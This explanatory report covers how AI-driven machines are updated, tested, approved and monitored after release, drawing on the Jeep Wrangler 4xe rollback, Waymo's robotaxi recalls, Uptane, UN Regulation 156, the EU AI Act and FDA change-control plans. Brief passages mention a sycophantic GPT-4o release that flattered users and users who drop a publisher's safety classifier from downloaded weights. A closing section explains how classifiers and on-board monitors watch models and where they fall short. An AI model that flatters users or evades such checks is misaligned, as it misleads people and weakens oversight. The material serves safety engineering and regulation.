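Uptane normally stops a car from installing older software, because an attacker could use an old version to bring back a security flaw that the manufacturer has fixed. But a manufacturer sometimes needs to reinstall an old version because the new one doesn't work.

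Uptane uses a number called a release counter to deal with this conflict. A car rejects any package whose counter is lower than that of its current package. The guide advises manufacturers to raise the counter only when cars must never return to earlier versions, such as after closing a security hole. Suppose versions 1 and 2 both have counter 5, and version 3 closes a security hole and has counter 6. A car can go back from version 2 to version 1, but not from version 3 to either.

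The manufacturer's staff can still override this by using the offline keys to give version 2 a new counter of 6. That takes longer than an automatic rollback, and it reopens the security hole.

The hosted models described above largely avoid this difficulty. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o on its own servers without needing 500 million devices to accept an older file.

### The Jeep update of October 2025

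On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an update to its Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer FCA US filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the update could disrupt communication between two of the car's computers. These were the telematics box, which connects the car to outside networks, and the hybrid control processor, which helps control the drive system. The disruption could make the processor reset, and a reset on the road could cut drive power without warning.

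The update didn't contain an AI model, but new weights can reach a car through the same kind of channel. The case is also an example of a change to one computer disabling another that the manufacturer did not intend to change.

Bell (2025) reports in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* that owners had installed the update by accepting a pop-up message. Some then lost power while driving, and others were stranded. The problems appeared over a weekend, which made matters worse, and some dealers didn't know that the update was responsible.

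Jeep cancelled the update and on Saturday evening sent another that restored the previous version. The second update installed automatically, without a pop-up, but the car had to be switched on in an area with good mobile coverage. Jeep advised owners to leave the car on for at least ten minutes and then restart it. The recall report describes the temporary fix as a change to a "backend policy", which suggests that FCA US also changed settings on its servers.

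Hurd (2025) reports in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that the rollback solved the problem but came too late for owners who had already taken their cars to a dealer, many by tow truck. Hurd notes that rolling back was safe because the update had not fixed anything critical. If it had fixed a serious security flaw, Jeep would have had to choose between two dangerous versions.

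The repair also depended on the cars being able to receive it. If the update had disabled their mobile connection, technicians might have had to visit every car, unless the cars could return to the old version on their own.

FCA US recalled 24,238 vehicles in the United States. The Car Guide lists another 1,707 in Canada. As of 15 October, the company knew of no accidents or injuries. In a later letter to owners, FCA US said a permanent remedy was not yet available.

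The public documents don't show whether Jeep tried the update on a small group first. By 14 October the US regulator had received more than 200 complaints, equal to about 0.8% of the recalled vehicles. If owners in a trial group had complained at the same rate, a trial of 100 cars would have had a 56% chance of producing at least one complaint, and a trial of 500 cars a 98% chance. Data from the cars could have revealed the resets sooner, since many owners who have a problem don't contact the regulator. But the trial would have had to last several days and include normal driving.

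### How long a fleet takes to update

Some machines take months to receive a repair because they rarely connect. Suppose each device connects at random times, on average once every 30 days, and installs the update the first time it connects. The share still without the update after t days is:

share without the update = e^(−t/30)

The table applies this to 10,000 devices. The last column shows the case where 3% of them never connect, for instance because their owners switched off the connection or keep them somewhere without coverage.

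| Days since release | Without the update, if all connect | Without the update, if 3% never connect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7,919 | 7,981 |
| 30 | 3,679 | 3,868 |
| 60 | 1,353 | 1,613 |
| 90 | 498 | 783 |
| 180 | 25 | 324 |

After 90 days, about 5% of the devices still lack the update even if all of them eventually connect. If 3% never connect, they make up over a third of the devices without the update after 90 days and nearly all of them after 180. Waiting longer won't update these devices, so the manufacturer has to contact the owners or send someone.

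The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only half of all connections lead to an installation, because the battery is low or the owner postpones it, the average wait doubles to 60 days and 2,231 of the 10,000 devices lack the update after 90 days. If instead half the devices connect every five days on average and the other half every 55, the average interval is still 30 days, but about 970 devices lack the update after 90 days instead of 498.

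These are illustrations, not measurements. Uptane's standard notes that vehicles can be offline for long periods and miss required updates, but it gives no figures for how many do. Under its catch-up procedure, a car that has missed several changes of the Root keys downloads the new key lists one at a time, and each list must carry signatures from both the old keys and the new ones.

Slow uptake also limits the damage from a faulty update. If the manufacturer cancels the update after one day, only about 330 of the 10,000 devices would have installed it, compared with about 6,300 in a fleet whose devices connect once a day on average. But the rarely connected devices wait longer for the repair. About 120 of the 330 would still have the faulty version 30 days later, while almost all the affected devices in the other fleet would get the repair within a week.

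A manufacturer can withdraw a model from offline machines by making the model's permission to run expire unless the machine regularly contacts a server to renew it. With a 30-day limit, no machine could use a withdrawn model for more than 30 days. However, in the example above, 37% of the gaps between connections last longer than 30 days, so the limit would also disable many working machines.

### Automatic updates or a stable version

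Automatic updates get repairs to more machines sooner because they don't depend on owners noticing and acting on a message. This matters most when a fault endangers other people. If a car sometimes fails to brake for pedestrians, its owner may be willing to postpone the repair, but the pedestrians have no say in that decision.

Owners also have good reasons to want a version they know, because a new one may be better on average and still cause problems for people who have adapted to the old one. A factory may have spent weeks adjusting its production line to a model that inspects parts. If an update makes the model stricter, the line could start rejecting good parts overnight. A driver who is used to how early a car brakes may react badly when that changes.

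The Jeep case supports both sides. Owners who ignored the first pop-up for two days avoided the fault, while those who had accepted it got the repair sooner because Jeep did not ask them again. Asking for consent gave owners little protection, since they had no way to know that an infotainment update could affect the drive system. A delay would have protected them better, but if every owner waits, nobody discovers the fault, so the manufacturer still needs a trial group that has agreed to go first.

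Letting owners keep old versions also makes more work for the manufacturer. If owners can accept or refuse each of five independent updates, the fleet can contain 32 combinations of software, and the manufacturer has to check that the next update works with all of them. It can reduce this work by supporting only a few complete versions, each for a fixed period.

A reasonable compromise is to separate urgent repairs from other changes. The manufacturer would install a repair for a dangerous fault automatically, at the next safe opportunity, and let owners postpone changes to how the machine normally behaves. It would also describe those changes in advance, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o. This works best if the repair is in ordinary software. When the fault is in the model itself, the manufacturer may have to retrain it, which can also change behaviour that wasn't faulty. Owners then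 can't get the repair without those other changes, and the manufacturer has to find out what they are before sending the update.

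## Testing a changed model and getting it approved

A change that repairs one behaviour of a model can damage another, so developers have to retest the behaviours they didn't mean to change. Tests before release can find many new faults, but it can take millions of miles of driving to show that a rare fault is absent. Waymo issued at least five recalls of its robotaxi software between December 2025 and November 2026, and its cars made similar mistakes after two of the repairs. Laws differ on whether a regulator has to approve a change before the machines receive it.

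### Why a repair can cause a new fault

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different behaviours. The weights that help a car recognise a delivery van also help it recognise a school bus, so if developers retrain the model only on pictures of vans, it may get worse at recognising buses. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a simple model has two inputs. One is the apparent brightness of a vehicle's flashing lights, from 0 to 1. The other is 1 if the vehicle is standing still and 0 if it is moving. The model multiplies each input by a weight of 0.8 and adds the results. If the total is above 1, the car waits behind the vehicle; otherwise it drives past. The cars keep getting stuck behind parked vans, so the developers retrain the model on pictures of vans, and the weight on the second input falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

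| Stationary vehicle ahead | Brightness of lights | Total before retraining | Total after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van with hazard lights | 0.5 | 1.20 (waits) | 0.90 (drives past) |
| School bus in ordinary light | 1.0 | 1.60 (waits) | 1.30 (waits) |
| School bus in bright sunlight | 0.6 | 1.28 (waits) | 0.98 (drives past) |

The repair works for the van, and the retrained model would pass a test with buses in ordinary light. It fails only when sunlight makes the bus's lights look faint.

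Developers can reduce this risk by mixing examples of the old behaviours into the new training data, or by putting the change into an adapter and leaving the original weights fixed. Neither method guarantees that those behaviours stay the same, because the training data can't cover every situation and an adapter still changes the model's outputs.

A new model can also cause a fault in a program that relies on its output, even if nobody has edited that program. Something similar happened in Waymo's cars in 2025.

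### The school-bus fault

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars did this, but they also had a feature that made them move on if they were holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in and the regulator, NHTSA, published, describes how the two behaviours conflicted.

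A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The feature for priority vehicles was older than the release and had not caused this behaviour before. As in the example of the vans, an improvement in one place caused a fault in another, although Waymo did not specify whether the change involved retraining a neural network.

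Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after it installed the release widely. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. The company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. By then its cars had received 12 traffic citations because of the fault, though they had not hit anyone.

### Regression testing

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't. In regression testing, developers run both versions on the same stored cases and list every regression. They need the list because the overall score can rise even when some cases get worse. Suppose the old version handles 9,700 of 10,000 scenes correctly and the new one handles 9,780. The new version may have fixed 200 scenes and broken 120 others. If those 120 include most of the scenes with school buses, the developers should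 not release the new version.

After each incident, engineers usually add the case to the test collection so that they will notice if a later version brings the fault back. The collection therefore represents past problems much better than new ones. Developers who try many versions and keep the one with the best score also end up with a model that suits these particular cases, so they need a second collection that they rarely use.

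### Replayed recordings

The cheapest test cases come from the fleet's own recordings. Developers feed stored camera images and other sensor data into the new model and compare its outputs with the old model's, or with what a careful driver would have done. A data centre can replay thousands of hours of driving overnight without putting anyone at risk.

However, a recording doesn't respond to the new model. Suppose the new model brakes where the old one kept a steady speed. After two seconds of moderate braking, at 3 metres per second squared, the car would be 6 metres behind its recorded position. The next recorded image would still show the view from the old position, and the driver behind would behave as if the car had not slowed down. Replay is therefore good for checking what a model recognises and what it decides first, but poor for checking what happens next.

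Recordings also contain only situations the fleet has encountered. If the old version always avoided a certain junction, there are no recordings of that junction on which to test the new version.

### Simulation

In a simulation, the model's commands move a simulated car, and software calculates the next sensor readings and how other road users react. Developers can test situations too dangerous to test on a road, such as a child running out from behind a van, and vary them systematically. Ten values for each of five factors, such as the car's speed and the child's position, give 100,000 versions of one scene.

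A simulated pedestrian does only what the programmers or their data allow. Simulated camera images also lack some of the dirt, glare and odd reflections of real ones, and a model can react to differences that people hardly see. Above all, a developer has to think of a scene before simulating it. In one of Waymo's recalls, described below, a car failed to retain a police officer's stop signal when passing traffic hid the officer. Developers can easily simulate this, but only if they think of hiding the officer after the signal.

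### Silent running beside the live model

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the machine runs the old and new models on the same live sensor data, but only the old model's output goes to the motors. The software stores the cases in which the models disagree, and engineers decide which was right.

This can reveal situations that nobody thought of simulating. It would probably have exposed a fault like the one with the school buses, since the old version would have waited when the new one would have gone. But the engineers would have had to find that case among many harmless disagreements. If 200 cars drive five hours a day and make ten decisions a second, they make 36 million decisions a day. If the models disagree on 0.01% of them, the engineers have 3,600 cases to examine every day.

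Silent running also misses any mistake that both models make, because there is no disagreement to record. As in a replay, the new model's decisions are never carried out, so the test can't show how it would handle their results. The machine also needs enough memory and computing power for two models, which a small on-board computer may not have. The test creates a hazard if the second model slows the first one down.

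### Staged release as a test

A staged release starts with a small trial group. It is the first test in which the complete system acts on the real world, so it can reveal faults that depend on how people react to the machine. Operators get a fairer comparison if another group keeps the old version in the same city during the same weeks. Otherwise, a change in weather or traffic can look like an effect of the update.

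Cars in a trial during the summer holidays would encounter hardly any school buses. Some faults also appear only when the whole fleet has the new version. A change that makes each car request help slightly more often can go unnoticed in 50 cars but overwhelm the remote staff when 2,500 cars have it, much as requests for help did during the San Francisco blackout.

Waymo's August release seems to have gone through such a stage, since Waymo did not install it widely until mid-September, about four weeks after its date. The company knows of no school-bus case from those weeks.

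Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers take part in a staged release without agreeing to it. When the new version is a repair, a slower release also leaves the old fault in some cars for longer. The last of the 12 school-bus citations dates from 14 November, nine days after Waymo began installing the repair and three days before it finished.

### The rule of three

Even a test without any failures leaves some uncertainty, which the rule of three measures. If a machine has driven N miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/N per mile. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failure. With a failure rate of r per mile, that chance is:

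chance of no failure in N miles = e^(−rN)

If rN is 3, the chance of seeing no failures is 5%. A failure rate above 3/N would therefore have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

To rule out a rate above one failure per million miles, an operator needs 3 million miles without a failure. A test fleet of 200 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers 30,000 miles a day, so the test takes 100 days. If a failure occurs, the operator needs more miles to support the same claim.

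| Failures during the test | Miles needed | Days for 200 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 100 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 158 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 210 |

The test is also hard to pass. A model that fails on average once every 2 million miles, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million miles without a failure. A model that fails on average once every 10 million miles has a 74% chance.

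The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The software stays the same. Waymo began to replace its August release after 11 weeks. In that time the 200 cars would drive 2.3 million miles, which isn't enough, and in principle the count starts again with each new version.
- The test miles resemble the miles that the machine will drive later.
- Someone notices every failure. If the operator detects only half of them, it needs twice as many miles.
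- Failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

The last assumption often fails for a fleet. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, but on only three days, because several cars met the same kind of closure within hours. A fleet can drive millions of miles without a failure because its routes had no closures of that kind.

Counting situations can therefore be more informative than counting miles. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. In a million miles without a failure, it meets 200 buses, so the upper bound on its failure rate per encounter is 3/200, or 1.5%. If a fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses a day, that bound still allows up to 15 illegal passes a day.

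Deaths are too rare for this kind of test to be practical. Traffic in the United States kills roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven, so an operator would need 240 million miles without a death to rule out a higher rate. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), NHTSA put Waymo's driving at 2 million miles a week. At that pace the test would take 120 weeks, far longer than a version usually stays in use. A larger fleet would shorten the test but expose more people to the version being tested.

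### Waymo's recalls

The five recalls were for faults that these tests missed. Each is legally a recall, although Waymo owns the cars and no customer had to take one to a workshop. The table includes both the software repairs and the limits Waymo put on its cars' operation.

| Recall | Vehicles | Limits on operation | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | None reported | 5–17 November 2025 |
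| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | From 20 April | Unfinished when Waymo filed |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | In April, and again from 19 May | 16–29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | From 6 November, tighter from 10 November | Unfinished when Waymo filed |
| Manually directed intersections, November 2026 | 4,488 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November |

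The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. Its sensors had worked, so the fault was in how the system used that information. On the same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

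These limits for fast roads may not have been enough, because they would not necessarily have kept the cars off slower ones. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### The freeway repair and what followed

The construction-zone fault appeared in Phoenix in April, when six cars drove past signs that closed a freeway ramp, and in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company limited freeway driving after each group of events.

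Waymo's repair improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones higher priority and made the cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also improved the maps of planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

Waymo resumed freeway service with this repair. It told NHTSA that it began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway operations on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, and UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*, which relays a report by The Verge, dates it to the end of July. The dates may differ because the return was gradual, with cars back on some freeways in June and freeway rides available to passengers in more cities later.

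By autumn the cars were again entering closed lanes. Waymo counted eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 6 November the company restricted where the cars could drive, but three more entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. Waymo then tightened the restrictions, which covered all 4,488 cars by 11 November.

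On the same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for tests as well as for passengers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the two events that the DMV cited. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

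The police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but that he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A traffic break has no road sign or lane marking for a model to recognise, and it may be rare in the training data.

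*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction-zone events had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. The ban will stay in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults. CBS News reported that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

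It is unclear why the June repair fell short. The November cases may have involved a different layout of cones, or a later release may have damaged the repair. Waymo has attributed the closed-lane events to unusual circumstances, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo filed its other November recall on the same day, 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that both recalls covered all 4,488 cars. The other recall followed a crash on 8 May, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car site AutoSpies. A robotaxi stopped at a hand signal from a police officer directing traffic, but crossing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and hit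 a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

The system had recognised the signal but had not kept it in memory while the officer was out of sight. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo knows of no other collision caused by this fault. The company began installing a repair in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. For most of that time, cars without the repair could still encounter an officer at an intersection.

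### Limits first, repairs later

Waymo restricted its cars before it had finished repairs for problems with floods, construction zones and closed lanes. An operator can often impose such restrictions within a day, because it only has to change maps or instructions. A repair to the driving software takes longer to develop and test. Waymo started installing its freeway repair four weeks after the May events.

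A limit can also fail, as the three cars on 9 November showed, and an operator may not want to impose one. On 20 November 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were getting on and off buses, until the company could guarantee that its cars obeyed the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo had already finished installing its repair, but by 1 December the district had reported another citation, the 20th of the school year.

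A year later, the effect of that repair is still disputed. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an investigation of 2,895 cars because most of the reported school-bus violations had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later cases, Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

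Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because schools close for much of the summer and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness records the violation. To apply the rule of three, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met and how reliably Waymo noticed its own mistakes.

### How the crash rates compare with those of human drivers

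Despite these faults, Waymo's cars appear to have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025 the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR noted that independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer. By November 2026 Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter.

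The percentages are Waymo's own, and they depend on which human driving Waymo compares itself with. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose a car crashes four times per million miles on streets and once per million on freeways. If it has driven only on streets and then moves a quarter of its miles to freeways, its average falls from 4 to 3.25 even though it drives no better. A fair comparison has to use the same mix of roads for both, and Waymo says it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks.

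Raw counts are even harder to interpret. Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to the trucking magazine Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). The count doesn't establish who caused the crashes, and it mainly reflects how many driverless cars Waymo has on the road. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the rate per million miles was falling. For example, a fleet that drives four times as far with a crash rate a quarter lower has three times as many crashes.

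A low crash rate is also compatible with the recalls. A robotaxi doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, so it can avoid many common crashes and still drive into a closed lane that almost any person would avoid. Such faults hardly affect the crash statistics. Waymo linked only one collision to the hand-signal fault and none to the school-bus or closed-lane faults. If one illegal pass of a school bus in 1,000 hit a child, a dozen passes would most likely add no collisions to the statistics.

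The averages also combine many versions of the software. They are good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and operating its cars has worked so far, but weaker evidence about a version the company installed last week.

### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority has to approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156 covers software changes after that approval. In the EU it has applied to all new cars since July 2024.

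The manufacturer first has to set up a software update management system, which is a documented procedure for preparing, checking and recording updates. An authority audits the procedure and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer works out whether the change affects anything the authority approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the manufacturer has to get the approval extended or apply for a new one. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can record its reasons and release the update. An identification number in the car shows which approved software the car has.

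This keeps small corrections quick, and it works well if engineers can tell in advance which functions a change will affect. Retraining makes that difficult, because a team that retrains a model to read speed-limit signs may also change how it detects pedestrians. The manufacturer can then support its answer only with regression tests, and the authority mostly has to trust that the tests were good enough.

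The United States has no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and require recalls afterwards. Waymo could therefore finish installing the school-bus repair on 17 November 2025, before it decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December. California's DMV has some control through its permits, but it used that power on the freeways only after the June repair had failed to prevent new incidents.

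### "Substantial modification" in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. Either the provider or an independent body does the assessment. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

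If a system keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the provider described in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. Anyone else who substantially modifies the system takes over the provider's duties. For example, a hospital that retrained a high-risk diagnostic model for a new purpose could become its provider under the law.

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Cars mostly fall outside these duties because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

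Factory robots come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own, narrower definition of a substantial change. A physical or digital change is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protection, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. If a factory retrains the model in a robot arm and the arm only sorts parts less accurately, the change isn't substantial. The change probably is substantial if the arm now reaches into a walkway and the factory has to connect a new light barrier to the safety controls. The factory then has the duties of a manufacturer for the part of the machine that the change affects.

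Under both laws, whoever makes the change is the first to judge whether it is substantial. This poses the same difficulty as Regulation 156, because a developer who doesn't know what retraining has altered can't be sure of the answer.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has an approval process for models that change often. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI in December 2024.

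A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks.

Suppose a program finds signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan might also require each version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and to do no worse than the previous version for any age group. The manufacturer then couldn't use the plan to release a version that finds only 94%, or one that also looks for tumours, because that would be a new use.

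With this method, any argument about the tests happens before anyone knows the results and before the manufacturer has a finished product waiting for release. But a plan covers only the changes and tests that its writers thought of. A similar plan for Waymo's August 2025 release could have permitted a new prediction method, but the required tests would have caught the school-bus fault only if they had included a car already waiting for a bus.

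### Fast repair or approval of a fixed version

The case for fast repair is that a known fault does harm for as long as it stays in use. Waymo's cars received their 12 school-bus citations in 50 days. At that rate, they would have received about 22 more if a regulator had taken 90 days to approve the repair. Delay is worse if an attacker is already exploiting a security hole.

The case for approving a fixed version is that someone without a commercial interest checks the evidence, which remains valid because the software does not change. Repeated changes make it hard to build a long record for any one version. A fast repair can also be incomplete. Waymo's cars continued to commit violations at school buses after November 2025 and entered closed lanes again after June 2026.

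Prior approval probably would not have prevented either. A regulator would have relied on the same recordings, simulations and test drives as the company. The first of the closed-lane cases that Waymo reported in November came more than three months after the cars began returning to freeways. Approval might still have helped by forcing the company to state beforehand how many closures its cars had to pass without a mistake.

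Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for driving software that keeps changing, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. A recall used to mean that there was a defect and that a new part would fix it. With software, the company may have installed the fix before the public hears of the recall, and it may be months before anyone knows whether it worked.

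Treating limits and repairs differently would ease the conflict. An operator could restrict its machines immediately, without approval, but would need to present evidence before lifting the restriction. The fault would then do less harm during testing, and a slow approval would mainly affect the service. California's freeway ban works this way. The DMV has not published a number that Waymo must reach, but by the rule of three, Waymo would have to pass about 300 varied closures without a mistake to show that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closed lanes. It could run these tests with trained staff at the wheel.

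Limits have drawbacks. Robotaxis that can't use freeways take longer routes on local roads, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. Owners of private cars may lose a function they paid for, and a hospital may have no other device to use in the meantime. Limits also work best for faults tied to a place or a time. Waymo could take its cars off the freeways, but it would be harder to keep them away from police officers directing traffic, who could be at any intersection in the city.

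## Monitoring a machine that is not always connected

The provider of a hosted model can inspect every request as it arrives, while the publisher of a downloaded model normally can't see how people use it. The operator of an embedded model sees what the machine records and later uploads. A machine with many sensors can upload only a small part of its data, so the operator may never learn of a failure if the machine didn't save the data from it. Software on the machine can detect some failures as they happen, but such software missed two-thirds of the failures at one task in a 2026 test on physical robots.

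### What providers and publishers can see

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers. A classifier can check the request before the model answers, as Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 does, and another can check the answer before the user receives it. The provider can also compare an account's requests over several days, which helps it detect a dangerous task that someone has split into steps that look harmless. Staff can read flagged conversations if the provider's privacy policy and contracts allow it.

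A provider can have the data and still fail to notice a fault. OpenAI's servers handled every conversation with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, yet the company took about two days to recognise the problem. A provider also learns little about what happens after the model answers. If a hosted model controls a robot arm, the provider receives the camera images and sends back the actions, but it can't tell whether the arm hit someone outside the camera's view.

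The publisher of a downloaded model can count downloads, read bug reports and study examples that users post. An app developer can build usage reports into an app, but anyone who runs the weights in other software sends none. That user can also leave out any classifier that the publisher supplied with the weights.

### From the sensor to the reviewer

Telemetry is the data a machine records about itself and sends to its operator. A useful log contains sensor data, the model's outputs, the commands that reached the motors, the time and the software version. It needs both the outputs and the commands because another component may have changed or blocked an output before it reached the motors.

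The machine usually writes this data to a ring buffer, a temporary memory in which new data replaces the oldest, so a 30-second buffer always holds the last 30 seconds. When a trigger occurs, the machine copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a while. The saved recording can show what led up to a crash.

Common triggers for saving a recording are a collision, hard braking, an emergency stop, a person taking over the controls and a request for remote assistance. The machine keeps these recordings until it uploads them or needs the space for newer ones. It can send short messages immediately over a mobile network, but large files often wait until it reaches a depot with a faster connection.

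How long the operator keeps the files depends on its own policy and the law. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, if they control those logs.

Someone then has to examine the recordings. If each of 2,500 cars uploads ten 30-second recordings a day, the operator receives 208 hours of recordings daily. Watching them all once would take about 26 people working eight-hour shifts. Operators therefore use software to sort the recordings, and people see only some of them.

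### The bandwidth limit

Suppose a car's sensors together produce 1 GB of data per second. A connection of 80 megabits per second carries 10 megabytes per second, so the car can upload only 1% of its data, even if the connection never drops. Uploading the data from a ten-hour day would take 1,000 hours.

A 30-second recording from all the sensors is 30 GB and takes 50 minutes to upload, so the car could send at most 28 a day. Compressing the data to a twentieth of its size would let the car upload 20% of it. But compression can remove details that engineers need, such as a faint reflection that the model misclassified as an obstacle.

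The model's outputs take up much less space than the images it receives. π0 produces 700 numbers per run, which at two runs a second and four bytes per number is about 20 megabytes an hour. An operator can therefore collect all of a robot's planned actions but only a fraction of the images they were based on.

The events that trigger a recording determine which failures the operator can examine in detail. A trigger for collisions and hard braking could easily have missed Waymo's school-bus fault, because a car can drive past a stopped bus smoothly and without hitting anything. Random recordings can catch faults that no trigger covers, but they work poorly for rare ones. If cars save a random 1% of their driving, the chance of recording at least one of 12 violations is about 11%.

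An operator that learns of a fault from a complaint can send the fleet a new trigger, such as one that saves data from every encounter with a stopped school bus. This captures future encounters, but the operator can review past ones only if the car still has the data. A 4,000 GB drive holds 67 minutes of full sensor data, or about 22 hours if the car compresses it to a twentieth of its size.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations on board

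A neural network produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. A driving model that was not trained on flooded streets will still output a steering command when it reaches one. Developers can add a monitor that checks for signs of trouble inside the model or in its actions, and use its alarms to trigger a response.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined two such monitors. The first measures how unusual the model's features are. Features are the intermediate numbers that a network calculates on the way to its output. The developers run the training data through the model and record the average and spread of each feature. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations from normal. The Mahalanobis distance extends this idea to many features at once:

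distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the list of current features, μ is the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ is a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If two features normally rise and fall together, the distance is large when one rises and the other falls, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

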